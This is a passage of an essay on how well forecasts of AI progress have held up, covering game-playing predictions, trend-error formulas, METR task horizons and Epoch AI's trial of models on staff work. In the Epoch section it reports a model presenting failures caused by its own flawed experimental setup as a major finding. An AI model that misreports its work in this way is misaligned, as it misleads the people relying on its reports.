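Some models did much better than these averages suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91 per cent of all the riddles correctly, compared with about 66 per cent for people. Even if it got every original right, it must have solved about 82 per cent of the altered ones, roughly the human score. None of the models in that study used an extended reasoning mode. In the probability study, ChatGPT 5.4 did best on the misleading problems with such a mode switched on, scoring 84 per cent.

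Other studies also found that training models to reason helps. UNED's *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, a summary of a 2026 study of multiple-choice tests, reports much smaller drops for recent models trained this way. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, found a clear improvement, but scores still varied widely between versions of a simple problem that should have been equally hard. Companies have released stronger models since June, so these figures probably understate what the best models can now do.

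The mathematical results of 2026 are much harder to reconcile with Haigh's broader argument. He wrote that chatbots build sentences one word at a time from patterns in human writing, so their text was unlikely to contain new ideas. But an AI model has since settled the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample, which it could not have copied from its training text because nobody had written one.

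Models can evidently produce new ideas and still fail at easy puzzles. This may be because the well-known answer to a famous puzzle can mislead a model when someone changes the question, while an unsolved problem has no such answer. Mathematicians can also let a model make many attempts and check the result, whereas the riddle test scored each answer as given. Haigh was right that solving the standard Monty Hall problem is poor evidence of general reasoning. But he also treated failure on altered versions as a sign of the technology's limits, much as Lighthill had treated weak chess programs in 1972.

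Haigh also expects investors to be disappointed even if the technology lives up to the hype, as they were with American railways in the 19th century and internet companies in 2000. Cisco, which makes network equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. When Haigh wrote, it had higher sales and profits than in 2000 but was no longer among the 50 most valuable. He may be right about investors even though he underestimated the technology, but he gave no date by which to judge his forecast.

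## What separates a sound extrapolation from a mistaken one

Unlike Haigh's forecast about investors, most of the game forecasts included a date, so we can compare the evidence behind each one with the size of its error.

| Forecast | Measured quantity | Observations | Kind | Reason to expect progress | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer chess champion within ten years | None | Two unrated programs | Within-task | Better heuristics | Almost 30 years too early |
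| Samuel, 1964: computers that converse freely by 1984 | None | Mainly one checkers program | Cross-task | Programs would learn from experience | About 40 years too early |
| McCarthy, 1968: a program beats Levy by 1978 | None | A few programs, judged by impression | Within-task | More intelligent programs | 11 years too early |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990: champion perhaps in 1992 | Rating points per ply | Several rated machines | Within-task | A machine a thousand times faster | 5 years too early |
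| Dr. Dobb's, about 1993: champion in 1997 | Ratings | Many years of ratings | Within-task | Steady gains of 40 points a year | None |
| Hut, 1997: Go champion in 100 years or more | None | Impressions of existing programs | Within-task | Chess methods did not suit Go | Over 80 years too late |
| IBM, 2011: medical products within two years | Accuracy at a quiz | One match and many practice games | Cross-task | The software could read medical texts too | Roughly on time, but far below what IBM promised |
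| Coulom, 2014: Go champion perhaps in ten years | Handicap stones | Three results | Within-task | Gradual gains from existing methods | About 8 years too late |

Six of these forecasts concern progress at a single game. The three that started from a measured quantity missed by at most eight years, and the other three missed by 11 to more than 80 years.

Part of that difference comes from timing. In 1990 a machine champion was only seven years away, so nobody could have named a date that was 30 years too early. The errors look more alike as a proportion of the actual wait. Simon and Newell expected a machine champion to take ten years and it took nearly 40, while Hsu's team hoped for two years and it took seven. Coulom suggested ten years for Go and it took less than two. A measured quantity evidently helps, but a forecaster who has one can still be badly wrong.

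### Six tests

The cases suggest six questions to ask about a forecast:

1. Does it start from a measured quantity?
2. Are there enough observations to show a trend?
3. Is there a known driver that is likely to continue?
4. If the forecast concerns a different task, is there an argument that the methods will carry over?
5. Does the forecaster give an error range?
6. Does the forecaster lose something by being wrong?

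These questions fit the famous cases partly because they come from those cases, and people remember some of the forecasts only because they were so wrong. Each question also leads to the wrong conclusion in at least one case.

If we judge forecasts by whether they rest on a measured quantity, the Dr. Dobb's trend lines rank above Simon and Newell's prediction, as they should. Anyone could have checked the lines against new ratings each year, whereas Simon and Newell had no way to tell in 1960 that they were falling behind schedule. But a measured quantity isn't enough to make a forecast accurate, since Coulom had one too and it led him to expect a wait five times too long.

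Judging a forecast by the number of results behind it would have stopped people from concluding that Samuel's program was a master because it had won one game against Nealey. But it would also have led them to ignore the neural network of December 2014, which chose strong Go moves without any search. That single result was better evidence about the next two years than the whole record of handicap games.

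Chess forecasters knew that faster chips were driving progress. DARPA also counted on faster computers when it planned Strategic Computing in 1983, but the programme disappointed because speed was not the main thing its expert systems lacked.

IBM had no good argument that Watson's methods would carry over from a quiz show to cancer care. Investors in expert systems had a better argument, since the same software shell could be reused with different rules, but most companies could not maintain the rules it needed.

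J. C. R. Licklider guessed 15 years and gave a range of "10 or 500," so readers had reason not to plan around the 15. But I. J. Good also gave a range for the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine, and no such machine had appeared when that range ended in 2004.

Levy forecast better when he had money at stake. The forecast he bet on held, but his casual remarks of 1973 about International Masters and science fiction, with no money riding on them, were far too cautious. A stake did not guarantee accuracy, however, since McCarthy had put money on the other side of the same bet and was wrong by 11 years.

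### How quickly the error grows

For a trend in a measured quantity, there is a way to calculate how wide the error range should be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked it out for the costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels. They used the logarithm of cost, so that equal steps mean equal percentage changes, and assumed that each year's change is a steady drift plus a random shock:

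this year's value = last year's value + drift + shock

The shocks have an average of zero and a variance of K². A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, then assumes that it will continue for t years. Two things can go wrong. The future shocks add up, which contributes a variance of K² for each year, or K²t in all. The estimated drift is also slightly off, because past shocks affected it. Its variance is K²/m, and projecting it t years ahead multiplies that by t². The total is:

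variance of the forecast error = K²(t + t²/m)

For a forecast ten years ahead:

| Past changes used (m) | From future shocks | From the estimated drift | Total variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10K² | 10K² | 20K² | 4.5K |
| 2 | 10K² | 50K² | 60K² | 7.7K |

With only two past changes, most of the error comes from not knowing the trend. The formula also understates the error because it treats K as known. A forecaster usually has to estimate K from the same data, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). That correction is modest for ten changes and does not work for three or fewer. Simon and Newell had two unrated chess programs, which amount to at most one change, so they could not have calculated an error range.

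The same formula shows roughly how accurate a good chess forecast could have been. Suppose the best program gained 40 rating points in an average year, and a typical year differed from this by 30 points (an invented figure). If a forecaster in 1990 used ten past changes to look seven years ahead, the variance of the forecast error would be 900 × (7 + 4.9), or 10,710, and the typical error would be about 103 points. At 40 points a year, that is about two and a half years either way, so an error of five years would be unusual but not astonishing.

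Farmer and Lafond tested their method by forecasting from each year in the historical record, using only the previous five changes. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel out more slowly than independent ones would. After this correction, the ten-year forecast with ten past changes has a variance of about 40K² instead of 20K².

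They then added a number to the formula to account for these runs of good and bad years, and the revised formula matched the errors well at nearly every distance. They chose that number to fit the same errors, which makes the match less impressive. Using a longer history also reduced the errors, at least up to 16 past changes, the longest history they reported in detail.

The test probably makes trends look somewhat safer than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One was nuclear power, whose costs had risen, and a forecaster in the 1960s would not have known to leave it out.

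In one study of technology costs, basing forecasts on a plausible cause did little to improve their accuracy. Under Moore's law, in its general form, costs fall at a steady rate over time. Under Wright's law, they fall as manufacturers gain experience, measured by total production so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that in the vast majority of cases their forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Knowing the cause may still help a forecaster notice when a trend is about to end, for example if production stops growing.

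All of this applies only to extrapolation within a single task. The formula describes how far one series of measurements may drift from its own trend, so no number of chess ratings can reduce the uncertainty in a forecast about translation. The formula also doesn't prevent the first-step fallacy.

### How forecasters of AI have done

Most forecasts of human-level AI are cross-task, and they have a poor record. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when it would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like predictions that had already failed. If people in different decades all expected to wait about 20 years, they were probably not deriving their dates from measured progress.

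Muehlhauser advised against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern, because researchers with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts. He studied 65 forecasts from the same collection, which contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had assembled. About 70 per cent of them came from three sources: the five from early AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists, including a co-founder of MIRI, who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, most of which appeared on a website that MIRI had created.

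The collection contains only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, and all three projected when computers would match the estimated computing power of a human brain. They extrapolated a measured quantity whose growth had a known cause, but they needed a separate argument that a computer with that much power would think like a person.

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking a whole profession the same questions, as Michie had done in 1972. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about games as well as human-level AI. The typical researcher expected it to take about 18 years for a program to beat the best Go players after practising on no more games than those players had, and about 34 years for one to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest. Ten years after the survey, AI was settling mathematical problems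 that had been open for decades.

The same researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the wait at about 120 years. The two questions differ too little to explain a gap of 75 years, so the answers depended heavily on the wording. In a larger survey in 2023, the date for every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Estimates that shift this much in a year are weak evidence about when the event will happen.

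Forecasts of benchmark scores have done much better. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored and compared. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025:

| Benchmark or other measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
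| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

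The typical forecaster was close on benchmarks, where the largest error was an underestimate. Forecasts of the companies' revenue were less accurate, partly because they started from an out-of-date figure. Revenue at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even with the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

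These forecasters mostly came from the newsletter and social media audience of the group that ran the survey. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were about as accurate as those of people who expected such machines later. Two people can agree on next year's mathematics score and still disagree by decades about when such machines will arrive. Accurate forecasts within a task are therefore weak evidence of who is right about progress across tasks.

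### METR's measure of task length

People now most often extrapolate the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced it in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model succeeds at 50 per cent of the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, and usually finishes several times faster than a person.

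METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model on every task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (task length/horizon)^b)

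The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times out of five, was only 25 minutes. A curve through those two points has a b of about 0.8 and gives GPT-5 roughly a 26 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task.

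The curve describes an average over tasks, and individual tasks vary greatly. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore little help in predicting whether it can do a particular two-hour job.

Horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, but the rate depends on the starting date. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 days for models since 2023. After METR's November update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months, citing The Information. The next table applies each rate for one year to Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's November 2025 model. Its horizon was four hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's interview with a METR researcher,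 *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Projected horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
| 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 33 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 49 hours |

By November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend therefore gave a forecast that was much too slow, while extrapolating the trend since 2023 came fairly close. In Farmer and Lafond's data, forecasters did better with a longer history, but a longer history helps only while the drift stays the same. Here the drift seems to have increased, so the older data were misleading.

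### How forecasts from the trend have fared

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes how she handled this choice. Cotra, an experienced forecaster who had come third of 421 people in the 2025 survey, made a forecast on 14 January for the longest horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40.

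By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. That judgment may have been too harsh at the time, since the estimate's 95 per cent range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Later results supported it, since a working week is near the top of her forecast range and more than a month of the year is still to go. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is approximate.

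Other forecasts the year before had been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt recalled reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two. AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, included a curve on which the growth rate kept rising. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread, pointed out that this curve put the 80 per cent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes.

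Forecasters who expected a sharp acceleration overestimated progress in 2025, and those who relied mainly on the long-run average underestimated it in 2026. These errors were all much smaller than Simon and Newell's, but the forecasts covered only about a year. The fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by more than half in an average year. The improvement in a given year typically differed from that average by about as much as the average itself. METR's trend is faster still, and a five-year projection of it would have a very wide error range.

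### How good the measurements are

METR's trend tracks a measured quantity and has far more observations than anyone had for computer chess in 1957. It is weakest for the longest tasks. In January 2026 METR had measured how long humans took on only five of its 31 long tasks and had estimated the rest. In May it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR then added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

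The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the times people took on the tasks. None of his versions of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the latest rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months. The trend itself could be affected if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but he could not test for this.

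A more basic objection is that doubling the length of a task may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without that assumption. For AI, two-minute tasks were nearly as hard as 30-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This casts doubt on the speed of progress while horizons were between two and 30 minutes, but it matters less for recent models, whose horizons are well above that range.

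Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so nobody can say whether capability in general is growing exponentially. Elo ratings come somewhat closer, because each step multiplies the expected odds by the same factor. But a forecaster doesn't need equal steps to predict when models will complete week-long tasks in METR's collection. The objection is much stronger against using the chart to claim that machine intelligence is growing exponentially.

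### From test tasks to real work

Many readers of the chart draw conclusions well beyond software tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR warns against this because its tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people and results that a computer cannot score. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or outside contractor could do in two hours, since someone who knew the project would be faster. AI agents also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

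Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November update had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. One likely reason for these results is that companies improve their models by letting them practise on problems with automatic checks. That method has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm. If so, the known driver of METR's trend is weakest on the tasks to which people want to extend the trend.

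Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The 80 per cent horizons he estimated from the companies' models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes.

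Naam's article lists several replies from critics. One is that some of the tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible. This could matter a great deal, because no model can reach 80 per cent success if more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible. Critics also questioned the benchmark index he used to estimate the horizons, and suggested that Anthropic, which has published less data, might be far ahead of the other two companies.

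A gap in level also does not refute a trend. METR found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software, though from different starting points. If horizons in real work are 33 times shorter but double every 3.6 months, they are about 18 months behind. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Farmer and Lafond's formula shows why four months of data from one company cannot settle whether it will.

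### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI tested transfer by giving models work that its staff normally do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

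Hong and her colleagues counted a score of 65 per cent as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work that received it. The missing 35 per cent was often the part that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models.

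Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent on the tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, a difference that benchmarks did not predict, since the two were about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did, however, analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

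No model passed any task, but Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. That work is now partly automated. If Epoch removes every task that models master, models will always fail the remaining ones, and the list of failures won't show their progress.

In the six months before October, the best models went from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, to winning more than 90 per cent of attempts at its basic difficulty. Using this to forecast how models would do at Epoch's work would have repeated the old inference from chess, with little argument for why skill at the game should carry over to research.

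Epoch's trial can avoid that inference because it measures the work people want to forecast. If Epoch keeps its tasks and grading the same, predicting when models can do its staff's jobs will be a within-task extrapolation from the trial's scores. The best score rose from 65 to 82 per cent in about a month, between the first two rounds. That is a large gain, but two rounds give forecasters only one change to extrapolate from, no more than Simon and Newell had.
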